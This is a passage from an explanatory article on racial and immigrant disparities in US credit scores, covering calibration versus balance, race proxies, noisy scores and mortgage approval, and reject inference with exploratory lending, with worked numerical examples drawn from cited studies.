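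Lower incomes explain little of this. In the data for 2004 to 2008, average income accounted for about a tenth of the 21-point gap between Black and white people with the same score. VantageScore's formula doesn't seem to be the cause either. The researchers found much the same pattern when they built their own prediction from the credit files, so they attribute it to the information in the files.

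A perfectly calibrated score would therefore be worse for Black borrowers on average. Bakker and colleagues estimate that using race as a predictor, which US law forbids, would widen the gap between average Black and white scores from 100 points to about 130.

The evidence on sex is less detailed. In the July 2025 version of their paper, Bakker and colleagues write that they found no meaningful differences between men and women in any of their later analyses, including the calibration test. This suggests that US scores don't overstate the risk of women as a group.

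### Why thin files can make a group look safer

Credit scores understate Black borrowers' risk most in their early to mid twenties, when their files are thinnest. Bakker and colleagues report that Black 25-year-olds are 23% more likely to fall behind on payments than white 25-year-olds with the same score. This figure comes from a regression of delinquency on score and race, so it probably means 23 percentage points. The gap narrows by age 30 and stays about the same at older ages.

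Scarce data can make scores understate the risk of a group with higher delinquency, which is why scores are not harshest on Black borrowers when their files contain least. Suppose that 60% of one group and 30% of another will fall behind on a debt. If everyone's file is empty, everyone gets the same score, despite the 30-point difference in delinquency between the groups. As the files fill up, missed payments lower the scores of the people who missed them. More people in the first group have missed payments, so its average score falls further, and the difference in delinquency between members of the two groups with the same score shrinks.

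The pull of credit scores towards the average for similar files disadvantages recent immigrants, but it benefits young Black Americans as a group.

The age pattern fits the thin-file explanation but doesn't prove it, because the researchers compared people by age, not by how much was in their credit files. The gap also never closes, even though most people have plenty of accounts by 40, so thin files can't be the whole reason scores understate Black borrowers' risk.

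### Borrowers who never miss a payment

Even when a group benefits overall, reliable borrowers within it can be at a disadvantage. The *Online Appendix* to the paper by Bakker and colleagues reports a balance test for the same people, born between 1978 and 1985. Among those who didn't fall 90 days behind between 2016 and 2020, the average score in 2016 was 75 points lower for Black people than for white people, 36 points lower for Hispanic people and 17 points higher for Asian people. People from low-income families scored 41 points lower than people from high-income families.

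Some of these people had missed payments before 2016, which would have lowered their scores for good reason. The researchers therefore also looked at people with no late payments before or after the date of the score. Horwich, a writer at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, describes the 2025 results in *Why do some people pay loans on time?* (2026). Among 25-year-olds with no such late payments, Black consumers scored over 30 points lower than white consumers and Hispanic consumers 13 points lower, while Asian consumers scored 10 points higher. The gap for Black consumers shrinks by more than half by middle age.

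On the invented scale used for Ana's score, dropping from 700 to 670 raises the estimated risk of default from 4.8% to 7.8%. That could mean a higher interest rate, or a refusal from a strict lender, for someone who has never paid late and never will. But a lender can't identify these people in advance, because the test uses their later repayments as well as their past ones.

The size of the gap depends on age and on the version of the paper. Bakker and colleagues put it at about 13 points across all ages in 2025, while the 2026 appendix reports 16 points for people born between 1978 and 1985. The appendix also reports an average score of only 551 for white people with spotless records, compared with 788 at age 35 in the 2025 version. Even people who later fell behind average 591 in the appendix, so the 551 must be a mistake or the result of an unexplained change in the sample. The gaps are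 similar in both versions, but they deserve less confidence than the calibration results.

The difference between people with no late payments must come from other features of their credit files, such as the share of credit limits in use, the age and type of accounts, or recent applications. One possible source is authorised-user accounts, which let a parent add a child to a credit card, giving the child a longer credit history. Black and Hispanic people are half as likely as white people to have one. The researchers didn't test how much each feature contributes, but thin files could plausibly hurt reliable Black borrowers through these features, especially at 25, when borrowers have had little time to build up other credit history.

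### Why a score can't pass both tests

When groups default at different rates, an imperfect score must fail either calibration or balance. The earlier score with only two values, 700 and 600, shows why. In Group A, 16% of people default, and the score gives 700 to six-sevenths of those who repay and to half of those who default. If it did the same in Group B, where 28% default, repayers would have the same average score in both groups, and so would defaulters.

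But the default rate among people who score 700 also depends on how many defaulters there are to begin with. If p is the group's default rate, t is the share of its repayers who score 700, and f is the share of its defaulters who do, then

default rate at 700 = p × f / (p × f + (1 − p) × t)

With t = 6/7 and f = 1/2, this is 10% in Group A and 18% in Group B. For people who score 600, the same calculation gives 40% in Group A and 58% in Group B.

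| | Defaults at 700 | Defaults at 600 | Average score of repayers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 10% | 40% | 686 |
| Group B, calibrated score | 10% | 40% | 650 |
| Group B, balanced score | 18% | 58% | 686 |

The developers could restore calibration by giving fewer people in Group B a score of 700, but some of those they moved down would be repayers, so repayers' average score would fall. The conflict disappears only if p is the same in both groups or if the score separates repayers from defaulters perfectly. The *Online Appendix* credits the general result to Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016).

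Actual US scores fall between the two rows for Group B. Black borrowers default more often than white borrowers with the same score, and Black repayers have lower scores than white repayers. Raising Black borrowers' scores would narrow the gap in repayers' scores but widen the gap in default rates at the same score. More informative credit files could narrow both gaps, because scores would then separate repayers from defaulters more accurately.

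Which test matters more depends on the question. Calibration shows whether a lender that relies on the score will misjudge its losses on a group. Balance is closer to a reliable borrower's concern, which is whether equally reliable people in other groups have better scores.

### The disagreement over mortgage applicants

Blattner and Nelson found no calibration bias among mortgage applicants. They used changes in mortgage supply to study people on the margin of getting a loan. Bakker and colleagues suggest that the two results can both be right, because mortgage lenders look at more than the score. A lender that also checks income, savings and employment may turn away many applicants whose scores understate their risk. The evidence from mortgages is still mixed, as Bakker and colleagues also cite Bhutta and Canner (2013) and Bayer, Ferreira and Ross (2016), who found that Black borrowers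 fell behind on mortgages more often than white borrowers with similar scores.

Blattner and Nelson also show that noise alone can make a score look miscalibrated. In the earlier model of two equally creditworthy groups, if the lender used raw signals without adjusting for noise, the noisier group would repay less often than the other group at high scores and more often at low ones.

Bakker and colleagues found no such crossover, since Black borrowers did worse at every score. Noise could still partly explain this if the groups also differ in average creditworthiness. Suppose the noisier group's mean is −1 instead of 0, while its reliability is still 0.4 and the other group's is still 0.8. At a signal of +1, the noisier group's members average −0.2, a full point below the other group. At a signal of −1, they average −1.0, only 0.2 below. The gap therefore grows as the score rises, as Bakker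 and colleagues reported in 2025.

Although noise contributes to the miscalibration, a lender that relied on the score alone would still lose more money than it expected on the noisier group. The remedy for noise is better information about individuals, because a different formula for the same files would not help.

### What happens when researchers guess race from postcodes

VantageScore's 2022 study concluded that VantageScore 4.0 had no racial bias. The study used data from 2014 to 2016 that didn't record each person's race, so it relied on the racial make-up of postcodes (ZIP codes). Bakker and colleagues tested the same score on people whose race they knew and found a large gap between racial groups. When they replaced each person's race with the racial make-up of the postcode, they reproduced VantageScore's result. They conclude that using postcodes as a proxy for race was the main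 reason the two studies disagreed.

Using postcode as a proxy for race can hide a gap in delinquency rates. Suppose that, among people with a certain score, 61% of Black borrowers and 47% of white borrowers fall behind. One postcode has 1,000 such people, half of them Black, and the other has 5,000, a tenth of them Black. The delinquency rates are 54.0% in the first postcode and 48.4% in the second. If researchers count everyone in the first postcode as half Black and everyone in the second as one-tenth Black, they get delinquency rates of 51.2% for Black borrowers and 49.0% for white borrowers, a gap of about 2 points instead of the true 14.

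The Federal Reserve Board found a similar effect on average scores. On its 100-point scale, white people's average was 28.4 points higher than Black people's when the Board took race from individual records, but only 15.1 points higher when it guessed race from the racial make-up of a person's census block, an area much smaller than a postcode.

A proxy can also work well for one purpose and badly for another. According to the *Online Appendix*, the median score in postcodes where more than 60% of residents are Black is 602, close to the true median of 604 for Black Americans. Comparing only average scores would therefore give no sign that the proxy could hide a calibration gap.

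Blattner and Nelson guessed race from names as well as addresses, which should be more accurate than using postcodes alone. Their method may still have hidden part of any calibration gap among mortgage applicants.

### Is delinquency a fair measure of risk?

A calibration test treats recorded delinquencies as the truth about who repays. This could mislead if Black borrowers pay more for credit, since a higher interest rate makes a loan harder to repay. The Federal Reserve Board estimated that Black borrowers' mortgage rates were 0.39 percentage points higher than those of white borrowers with similar scores. But it found that interest rates, loan types and lenders explained virtually none of the difference in repayment between Black and white borrowers with the same score. The Board estimated interest rates roughly, from loan balances and monthly payments, and left out upfront fees.

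Bakker and colleagues add that young adults most often fall behind on phone and utility bills, whose terms are standardised, so costlier loans can't directly explain those delinquencies. A low score could still contribute indirectly by cutting someone off from cheap credit, leaving them less able to pay their bills. The researchers did not measure how much a person's score affects their later repayment, leaving this to future work.

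Unequal reporting may also distort credit scores. A utility company may tell a credit bureau about customers only when they fail to pay, so years of paid bills go unrecorded while one unpaid bill appears as a delinquency. If such accounts are more common in one group, that group will look riskier than it is. The Board found that student loans and utility, medical and debt-purchase accounts made up only about 10% of apparently new accounts but more than half of those that went bad.

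Black borrowers still did worse than predicted when the Board's broad measure left out unpaid non-loan bills and public records. Their 5.6-point gap shrank by only about 0.1 points, so the reporting of household bills is unlikely to explain the result. This doesn't rule out subtler differences, such as lenders writing off or reporting some customers' debts sooner than others'.

The calibration result also doesn't show that lenders treat Black applicants fairly. Bakker and colleagues point to a large literature on racial gaps in lending, especially where loan officers have discretion. A loan officer can discriminate against an applicant even when the credit score understates the applicant's risk.

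### How many loans does a calibration test need?

Most of this evidence comes from large US datasets. A lender that wants to know whether its own model overstates the risk of, say, migrant customers has to run the test on its own loans. Suppose the model predicts that 8% of them will default, but the true rate is 6%. The number of loans it needs is roughly

n = ( (1.96 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₀ − p₁) )²

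where p₀ is the predicted rate and p₁ is the true one. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5% if the model is right, counting errors in both directions. The 0.84 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting the error if the model is wrong. With rates of 8% and 6%, the answer is about 1,340 loans, on which the lender would expect 107 defaults according to the model but only 80 in reality.

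A lender with 400 loans to the group would detect this error less than a third of the time. It would learn very little from finding no error, so a small group can go on being overcharged even after the model passes the test. Detecting a smaller error, with a true rate of 7% instead of 6%, would take about 5,600 loans. But about 100 people would be enough to detect a difference as large as the one between the 61% and 47% delinquency rates at a score of 650.

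These figures are for one average across the whole group, in which errors can cancel out, for example if the model overstates risk at low scores and understates it at high ones. To check five score bands separately, the lender would need enough loans in each, possibly 6,700 or more in total.

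## How much access to credit is lost?

Noisier credit scores may account for about half of the gap in US mortgage approvals between minority applicants and everyone else. Blattner and Nelson estimated this by modelling lenders' decisions and predicting what would happen if scores were equally precise for both groups. Using the same method, they found almost no effect for low-income applicants. Immigrants seem to have a different problem, since they start with good scores but get less credit than those scores suggest.

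### A lender with two noisy signals

The model extends the earlier one, in which a lender combines a noisy signal of an applicant's creditworthiness (here the log odds of repaying) with the average for the applicant's group. This lender sees two signals. One is the credit score. The other combines everything else the lender knows, such as the size of the loan relative to the home's value, the applicant's debts relative to income, and a loan officer's impressions. The lender's estimate is

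(h₁ × score signal + h₂ × other signal + h₀ × group average) / (h₁ + h₂ + h₀)

where h₁ and h₂ are the precisions of the two signals (1 divided by the variance of the noise) and h₀ is 1 divided by the variance of true creditworthiness in the group.

Suppose the group average is 0, h₀ and h₂ are both 1, and an applicant has a signal of +1 from the score and −0.5 from everything else. If the score has a precision of 4, the estimate is 3.5/6, or 0.58. If the score is noisier, with a precision of 1, the estimate is 0.5/3, or 0.17. A lender with a cut-off of 0.5 would approve this applicant only in the first case.

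Blattner and Nelson set the cut-off at the level where lenders break even. They assume that a default costs the lender 40% of the loan and that competition removes any profit.

### What bank examinations reveal

To estimate the model, Blattner and Nelson had to work out how much lenders know about applicants, so they compared the default rate of borrowers who only just qualified with the average rate among all approved borrowers. A lender with no information would approve people at random, and the two rates would be equal. The better the lender's information, the larger the gap between them should be.

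Credit files don't show which borrowers only just qualified, so Blattner and Nelson estimated their default rate using the Community Reinvestment Act. Under this 1977 law, federal examiners check whether banks lend enough in low- and moderate-income areas, and a bank that does badly may not get permission for a merger or a new branch. Examiners visit larger banks every two years and smaller ones every five, so the timing shouldn't depend on local demand for loans. Before an examination, banks lent more in the eligible areas than other banks did in the same place at the same time. If a bank makes ten extra loans because of an examination and three more borrowers default, the default rate among people who only just qualified is 30%.

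The actual default rates were 6.9% for minority borrowers and 6.3% for others. If lenders had held minority applicants to a stricter standard, the minority borrowers who only just qualified would probably have defaulted less often than the others, and they didn't. But a lender can apply the same standard to everyone and still make more mistakes about the group with noisier scores.

The last step is to work out how much of the lenders' information comes from the score. Noise in a score weakens its relationship with default. Blattner and Nelson therefore used the strength of that relationship, along with approval rates and the average scores of approved and refused applicants, to estimate the score's precision separately from that of the other signal.

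### What equal precision would change

The noise in the credit score has a standard deviation 2.2 times as high for minority applicants as for others. Lenders approve about 35% of minority mortgage applicants and over 50% of other applicants. In Blattner and Nelson's model, giving minority applicants scores as precise as everyone else's raised their approval rate by 8 percentage points, to about 43%, which closed about half the gap.

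Nearly half of the gain comes from lenders mistakenly refusing fewer people whom they would approve if they knew their true risk. Much of the rest seems to come from the curve between log odds and probability, which makes an uncertain applicant's expected risk higher than the central estimate. The size of this effect can be roughly calculated from Blattner and Nelson's figures, ignoring the second signal. With the current noisy scores, a minority applicant needs a central estimate of 3.2% or lower to keep their expected risk within 6.9%, the default rate of those who only just qualify. If their score were as precise as other people's, 5.7% would be low enough, and approvals would rise from 35% to about 42%. If the limit stayed at 3.2%, more precise scores would raise approvals to only about 36%.

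Much of the lost access can therefore arise without lenders overestimating the group's average risk.

Lenders also approve about 35% of low-income applicants, but equal precision would raise that rate by only 0.8 percentage points, roughly a twentieth of the gap with higher-income applicants. Blattner and Nelson say the gain is small partly because better scores also identify some applicants whom lenders now approve by mistake. They write in their abstract that equal precision would cut disparities for disadvantaged groups "by approximately half", but for approvals this is true only of the minority group.

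The estimate for low-income applicants is also less reliable. The F-statistic measures how strongly the examinations shift lending, and researchers usually want it to be above 10. For low-income applicants it is 6.11, so the estimated default rate of those who only just qualified could be far from the true rate.

The information lenders have beyond the credit score narrows the gap in mistaken refusals. When Blattner and Nelson removed this information from the model, the gap widened for both disadvantaged groups.

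### How far to trust the 8 points

The model assumes normal distributions, which matters more than usual because the estimated spread of risk is so wide. Among minority applicants, one standard deviation multiplies the odds of repaying by about 55. The assumed shape affects both the share of people near the cut-off and the extra risk that uncertainty adds for them. With a more lopsided distribution, the gain could be much smaller or larger than 8 points.

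The model assumes perfect competition, which probably makes the estimate too high. Under that assumption, lenders pass on the whole benefit of better information by approving more people. A lender with few rivals could keep some of that benefit as profit, and Blattner and Nelson cite growing evidence that competition in the mortgage market is imperfect.

The default rates for people who only just qualified come from refinance loans in low- and moderate-income neighbourhoods. Someone who refinances already has a mortgage on file, and credit scores are more accurate for people who do. First-time buyers have less informative files, so noise in their scores may reduce their access to credit more than these estimates imply.

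Leaving out interest rates could make the estimate of lost access too high or too low. A real lender can charge an uncertain applicant more instead of refusing, in which case the model overstates refusals and leaves out the people who overpay. Prices also complicate the use of bank examinations. Blattner and Nelson give the example of Fifth Third Bank, which responded to these examinations by waiving its lender fees for people buying homes in low-income areas. Such an offer attracts new applicants as well as helping those who would otherwise have narrowly missed out. Blattner and Nelson focus on refinancing partly because banks have less room to change the terms they offer on it.

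Finally, the model assumes that a person's risk stays the same when their score changes. Duarte and Fonseca (2026), in *Self-Fulfilling Credit Scores*, tested this using a 14-day cut-off that affects whether an extra credit inquiry counts against someone's score. An extra counted inquiry lowered scores by five points on average. It also raised the default rate over the next two years by 3.2 percentage points among people with earlier negative marks on their file, but had no effect on the default rate among people with clean records. More accurate scores could therefore reduce risk for some people whose scores rise and increase it for some whose scores fall. The assumption looks reasonable for people with thin but clean files.

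The 8 points are therefore a plausible rough figure for minority mortgage applicants in the US. We can't infer much from them about card or car loans, or anything about other countries.

### Immigrants with good scores and blank files

*Immigration and Credit in America* (Cookson, Guttman-Kenney and Mullins, 2025) studies people who, unlike most mortgage applicants, arrive in the US without a credit file. US lenders generally can't see foreign credit records, so a 35-year-old who has repaid loans in India for 15 years starts again with a blank file.

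The researchers used a 10% sample of TransUnion files from 2000 to 2024. Until 2011, the US government issued Social Security numbers in sequence, so the researchers could estimate roughly when someone received theirs from the first five digits. A person who received one at 21 or older is very likely to be an immigrant. The researchers classified about 2.1 million people as immigrants in a sample of 18.6 million.

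Immigrants quickly caught up with non-immigrants in having a credit card, but their card limits were lower for up to a decade. People who immigrated in their twenties were still less likely at 40 to have ever had a car loan or a mortgage. One would expect lenders to offer immigrants more credit, because their scores were on average 20 to 35 points higher than those of non-immigrants when they first appeared in the credit system. On the invented scale used for Ana's score, going from 660 to 690 cuts the estimated risk of default from 9.1% to 5.6%. Immigrants also went on to fall behind on payments less often.

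Cookson and colleagues also compared immigrants who were born in the same year but arrived a year apart. Ten years after immigration, the later arrivals still had less access to car loans and mortgages. The gaps between immigrants and non-immigrants remain when the researchers compare people in the same postcodes, so location doesn't explain them. Later arrivals also had more recent credit inquiries in their twenties, so a general lack of interest in borrowing doesn't explain the gaps either.

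If lenders relied on the score alone, people with higher scores should get at least as much credit as everyone else. The gap therefore suggests that a short credit history reduces access to credit beyond its effect on the score. A lender might set low limits for anyone with a new file, or treat a score of 700 based on one year of payments as less reliable than a 700 based on ten. Such caution can be sensible for thin files in general, but it looks excessive for immigrants. The Federal Reserve Board found that recent immigrants repaid better than their scores predicted, so the scores already overstated their risk before any further discount by lenders.

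Other explanations are possible, and Cookson and colleagues call short history only "one plausible mechanism". Lenders check income and savings as well as scores, and someone who arrived a year later has had a year less to build up either in the US. Some immigrants have temporary visas, which may put off lenders or make the immigrants reluctant to buy a home. Others leave the country, and if their old files stay in the data, they will look like people who never got a mortgage. More credit inquiries also don't prove more demand for mortgages, since people may be applying for cards.

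The sample could also miss some of the loss. It includes only people who have had a credit account, so it leaves out immigrants who never got credit. It also omits people without a Social Security number and does not show which people immigrated as children.

### When lenders make the same mistakes

A mistaken refusal does less harm if the next lender doesn't repeat it. Suppose 1,000 people, of whom 900 would repay, each apply to up to three lenders in turn, stopping when one approves them. Each lender refuses 20% of those who would repay and approves 10% of those who wouldn't.

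| | Lenders' mistakes are independent | Lenders' mistakes are identical |
|---|---|---|
| Good payers who get a loan | 893 of 900 | 720 of 900 |
| Bad payers who get a loan | 27 of 100 | 10 of 100 |
| Default rate among borrowers | 2.9% | 1.4% |

Each lender is equally accurate in both columns. When they all make the same mistakes, 180 good payers can't borrow from anyone. But bad payers also can't shop around for a lender that misjudges them, so fewer loans default and lenders can afford to charge less.

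Farboodi, Kondor and Kurlat (2026), in *Credit Markets with New Screening Technologies*, study this problem in a theoretical model where lenders also choose their interest rates. Borrowers differ in how hard they are to assess, and lenders can pay for more precise screening. If a lender misjudges a borrower, every lender with less precise screening does too, as explained in *Equilibrium Spillover of Big Data* (Farboodi, Kondor and Kurlat, 2025), which appears to be an earlier draft. Borrowers try the cheapest lenders first and move on to more expensive ones if refused.

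The market then splits into three groups of lenders. The cheapest lenders do only basic screening. They approve good payers who are easy to assess, along with some bad payers who look like good ones. The second group pays for precise screening and charges more to serve good payers whom the first group turned away. The third group lends to anyone, without screening, at very high rates. A reliable borrower with a thin file could easily end up borrowing from the second or third group, although the model doesn't explicitly include thin files or social groups.

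*Lending models that make similar mistakes can reshape borrowing costs* (Nordqvist, 2026), a news summary of the 2026 paper, reports that independent mistakes produce a smoother range of rates instead of three separate parts. Everyone in the main version of the model eventually gets credit, so shared mistakes raise the average price of borrowing but don't exclude anyone. When mistakes overlap, rates at a given level of screening can be lower even though the average borrower pays more. For example, if cheap loans fall from 8% to 7% and expensive ones from 20% to 19%, but the share of borrowers with expensive loans rises from 10% to 25%, the average rate rises from 9.2% to 10%.

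The model doesn't show how much real lenders' mistakes overlap. Some overlap is likely in the US, where lenders buy data from the same three bureaus and mostly use the same two brands of score. Switching models may not help much if the data stay the same. Predictions of default from one of Blattner and Nelson's machine-learning models had a correlation of 0.76 with VantageScore, though two good models will also agree because both are often right.

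The closest evidence on prices comes from *Regulating Credit* (Cherry, 2024), which studies US personal loans from non-bank lenders. When states enforced interest rate limits and supervised lenders more closely, lenders with advanced screening tended to leave. Those that stayed knew less about borrowers' risk and relied more on traditional credit scores. The departures raised prices and reduced lending to subprime borrowers. This fits the idea that people with poor scores lose out when every lender depends on the same information. But the market also lost competitors, so the study can't show how much of the price increase was due to scarcer information.

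The Becker Friedman Institute's *Competition and Selection in Credit Markets* describes research on US car loans, which found that more competition was associated with higher prices in markets with high-risk borrowers. One inefficiency in these markets is that each lender pays for its own screening, although a shared system could screen borrowers better for less money. A shared system would help borrowers with thin credit files most if it paid for information that no single lender could afford to collect.

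## Do refusals keep the data scarce?

Refusals keep data scarce for a lender that learns only from its own loans and refuses everyone above a fixed level of risk. If such a lender overestimates a group's risk, it stops lending to that group and never collects the repayment records that would correct the mistake. Shared credit files weaken this feedback loop, because someone refused by one bank may borrow from another. In the US, the loop probably explains little of the gap in scores between Black and white borrowers.

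When a lender refuses an applicant, it doesn't find out whether they would have repaid, so its next model has no outcome from them to help estimate the risk of similar people. The applicant also gains no new account, so a thin credit file stays thin. Blattner and Nelson call the long-run result "credit score hysteresis", meaning that unequal access to credit now leads to unequal credit data later. Keswani, Mehrotra and Celis (2024), in *Fair Classification with Partial Feedback*, point out that if a lender's model rates one group as riskier, the lender will approve fewer people from that group and so learn less about them than about everyone else.

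Missing outcomes can far outnumber recorded ones. In the 2012 data that *Hidden Tails* (2026) uses, the US online lender LendingClub made 53,367 loans and refused 337,277 applications, so repayment outcomes are missing for 86% of the applications.

### Three rounds of lending

Suppose a lender makes loans like Ana's, earning $1,000 if the borrower repays and losing $6,000 if they default, so it breaks even at a default risk of 14.3%. Groups A and B both have a true default rate of 10%, and the lender has records on 50 past borrowers from each. By chance, 8 of the 50 defaulted in Group A and only 2 in Group B. In each round, 200 people from each group apply. The lender can't tell the members of a group apart, so it approves all of them or none. It then updates its estimate of each group's default risk using all its records.

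| | Loans to Group A | Estimated risk of Group A | Loans to Group B | Estimated risk of Group B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past borrowers | 50 | 16.0% | 50 | 4.0% |
| After round 1 | 0 | 16.0% | 200 | 8.8% |
| After round 2 | 0 | 16.0% | 200 | 9.3% |
| After round 3 | 0 | 16.0% | 200 | 9.5% |

Lending corrected the estimate for Group B, which was too low, but the estimate for Group A was too high and never changes. After three rounds, the lender has refused 600 people from Group A, of whom 540 would have repaid, and has unknowingly missed out on $180,000 of profit.

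When a lender underestimates the risk of a group that is too risky to lend to, new loans also correct the estimate, but the lender loses money on them. If a third group has a true default rate of 20% but only 5 of its first 50 borrowers defaulted, the lender makes 200 loans and loses $80,000 before its estimate rises to 18% and it stops lending.

This asymmetry can turn uncertainty into an overestimate of risk. If many groups like A and B each have a true default rate of 10% and 50 past borrowers, the lender's errors cancel out at first and its estimates average 10%. But about 12% of the groups start with 8 or more defaults. The lender refuses these groups, so its estimates for them stay at an average of 17.6%, while its estimates for the others move towards 10%. The overall average therefore rises to about 10.9%, although the lender began with no bias against any group. With 500 past borrowers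 from each group, only about one group in a thousand would lose access this way.

Real lenders usually approve some members of every group, so the missing outcomes are mostly those of people who look risky. The risk of low-scoring applicants must then be estimated from the records of high-scoring ones. *Fair Decisions Despite Imperfect Predictions* (Kilbertus, Gomez-Rodriguez and colleagues, 2019) simulates this with FICO data for a population of 80% white and 20% Black applicants. The simulated bank needs 70% of its borrowers to repay. It starts by lending only to applicants above a chosen score, fits a logit model to their repayments, and uses the model to set a new lending rule. When the starting score was 650 or higher, the new rule was essentially useless, however much data the bank collected. The highest starting scores led to equal approval rates for the two groups, so a fairness check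 based on approval rates would not have revealed the problem.

Kilbertus and colleagues also prove that a lender can't reach the best rule if its first rule is stricter than the best one and its updates never lead it to approve a type of applicant it used to refuse. Many common learning methods keep refusing the same types of applicant when they make no errors on the loans in their data, because nothing prompts them to change.

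### Guessing how refused applicants would have repaid

Lenders have long used methods known as reject inference to estimate whether refused applicants would have repaid. Every such method relies on an assumption that the lender's own data can't confirm.

Extrapolation is the simplest method. The lender fits a model to its borrowers and uses it to predict whether refused applicants would have defaulted. This assumes that people with the same recorded features default at the same rate whether or not the lender approved them. The assumption fails if loan officers act on information that the model lacks, such as a court judgment for debt. Suppose 10% of approved applicants with certain recorded features default, and officers refused others with the same features because of court judgments. The model also assigns the refused applicants a 10% risk, which is probably too low. In a variant called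 parcelling, the lender sorts refused applicants into score bands and assumes a higher default rate in each band than its borrowers had. The result depends on the size of the increase the lender assumes.

Some newer methods extrapolate only where it seems safe. Ribeiro and Raimundo (2025) criticise "blind extrapolation" in *Balancing Performance and Reject Inclusion* and use an outlier-detection model to choose which refused applicants to label.

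Reweighting makes some borrowers count for more. If a lender approved 20 of 100 applicants with short credit histories, each of the 20 outcomes counts five times so that together they represent all 100. This relies on the same assumption as extrapolation. It also requires the lender to have approved someone of every type, because a lender that refused all 100 would have no outcomes to reweight.

A lender can also look at how refused applicants repaid other loans, as Blattner and Nelson did for mortgages. This provides real outcomes, but it assumes that people would have repaid the new loan much as they repaid their others, and it leaves out anyone without another loan. The refusal may also affect how someone repays their other debts. Duarte and Fonseca estimate that, among people with earlier negative marks on file, at least 13% of the relationship between credit scores and default is self-fulfilling,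 because a lower score makes default more likely. They add that developers who aim only to separate defaulters from repayers have no reason to limit this effect, because defaults caused by the score count as correct predictions.

When approval depends on things the data don't record, statisticians can use a more ambitious method. It needs a "shadow variable", a feature that predicts default but has no separate influence on approval. Bücker (2026), in *The price of a weak shadow variable*, re-examined a 2013 study he co-wrote, based on 9,780 applications to a German bank. The bank approved 4,000 of them, and 169 of those borrowers defaulted. The original study used months at the current address as its shadow variable because this had almost no effect on approval.

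It also had almost no relationship with default, scoring 0.33 on a test where the usual standard is 10. Of the bank's 13 features, only the credit bureau score passed, at 16.8, and the bank clearly used that to make decisions. At the published estimates, the weighted data held about as much information as 154 applications. Bücker found no usable shadow variable in LendingClub's much larger data for 2014 either. He argues that this is bound to happen when a lender chooses borrowers by predicting default, because the lender will use any feature that helps.

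### A test on applicants approved at random

The best way to check reject inference is to approve some applicants at random and see who repays. Few researchers have had such data. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) uses data from Monedo, a company that made small loans in Spain. The dataset has 39,579 approved applications, 18,047 refused ones, and 1,967 that Monedo approved at random, including some it would normally have refused. A loan counted as bad if the borrower was behind for at least three months in a row.

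Of the loans that Monedo approved normally, 39% defaulted, compared with 66% of those it approved at random, so the refused applicants were much riskier on average. The dataset's ratio of approved to refused applicants can't match the ratio across all of Monedo's applications, because even if every refused applicant in the dataset had defaulted, the overall default rate would be only 58%, below the 66% in the random sample. Kozodoi and colleagues put Monedo's usual approval rate at 20% to 40%. At a 30% approval rate, about 78% of refused applicants would have defaulted and 22% would have repaid.

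Kozodoi and colleagues then trained models using different kinds of reject inference and tested them on the random sample. Their own method first discards the refused applicants who are most and least like past borrowers. A simple model predicts whether each remaining applicant would repay or default, and the method adds those with the most confident predictions to the training data. It then trains a more powerful model on the enlarged data and repeats these steps until they stop helping.

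| Treatment of refused applicants | AUC | Bad loans among those the model would approve |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore them | 0.798 | 23.9% |
| Label them all as defaulters | 0.668 | 31.4% |
| Parcelling | 0.804 | 24.0% |
| Reweighting | 0.804 | 23.5% |
| Method of Kozodoi and colleagues | 0.817 | 22.1% |

(The last column is an average over approval rates from 20% to 40%.)

The established methods of accounting for refused applicants work only slightly better than ignoring them, and the new method gives a modest improvement. Assuming that everyone the lender refused would have defaulted makes the results considerably worse.

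Missing outcomes did more harm to testing a model than to training it. Testing only on approved borrowers typically gave an AUC error of 0.12. The researchers' alternative uses old scores to assign each refused applicant a random outcome, calculates the AUC, and averages the result over many repetitions. This reduced the error to 0.01. On a $375 loan where a default loses half the money, they estimate that better training would add $2.97 of profit and better testing would add $29.27.

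In simulations by Kozodoi and colleagues, models trained only on approved borrowers gave applicants scores that were too optimistic. Missing outcomes therefore don't always make refused people look riskier than they are. The direction of the error depends on why the lender refused them and how the model extrapolates. The study looked at all applicants together, so its results don't show whether any social group fared worse than others.

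A misleading test is more dangerous when a lender retrains its model repeatedly. If the lender becomes so strict that only 2% of its borrowers default, a model that predicts repayment for all of them is right 98% of the time, even if the lender is refusing thousands of good payers. Scarone (2026), in *Principled Bias Detection and Mitigation across the ML Data Lifecycle*, finds that standard measures can reward strategies that make the selection bias worse. He proposes lending to some applicants as an experiment, because this needs no assumptions about the missing outcomes.

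### Lending in order to learn

A lender can break the loop by giving every type of applicant some chance of a loan. Kilbertus and colleagues call this an exploring policy. Choosing at random for everyone would be very expensive, but the chance can be small for applicants who look risky, and the lender can go on approving everyone who looks safe. Their algorithm works as follows:

1. The lender sets a chance of approval for each type of applicant, and none of the chances is zero.
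2. It decides a batch of applications using these chances and records who repays.
3. It weights each outcome by 1 divided by the chance of approval, so someone who had a 10% chance counts as ten people.
4. It uses the weighted outcomes to adjust the chances in the direction that raises estimated profit, minus a penalty if approval rates differ between groups.
5. It applies the new chances to the next batch and repeats the process.

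The weights let the lender estimate how a new policy would perform before trying it. The estimated profit is the sum, over everyone who got a loan, of

(new chance of approval / old chance of approval) × (y − c)

where y is 1 for a repayer and 0 for a defaulter, and c is the share of borrowers who must repay for the lender to break even. On Ana's loan c is 6/7, so a repayer adds 1/7 and a defaulter subtracts 6/7, in the same proportion as the $1,000 profit and $6,000 loss. The drawback is that small chances produce large weights. If a lender approves risky-looking applicants with a 5% chance, every default counts as 20, and a few unlucky loans can distort the estimate. It can reduce this problem by combining data from several batches.

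Later researchers have mostly tried to make exploration cheaper. Yang, Liu and Naghizadeh (2025), in *Adaptive bounded exploration and intermediate actions for data debiasing*, explore below the cut-off only down to a limit, which they adjust as the lender learns. They also consider offering a small loan or a low-limit card first, which costs less but teaches the lender less, since someone might repay a small loan and default on a large one. Keswani and colleagues cap the expected share of bad loans in every round, so that the lender doesn't have to accept heavy losses to get better data later. They explore only among types of applicants for whom the lender has seen few outcomes.

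*Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem* (2020) considers the simplest theoretical case, in which the lender can't distinguish between applicants. The best policy in that case is to keep lending until the evidence becomes bad enough, then stop.

### What would a small trial cost?

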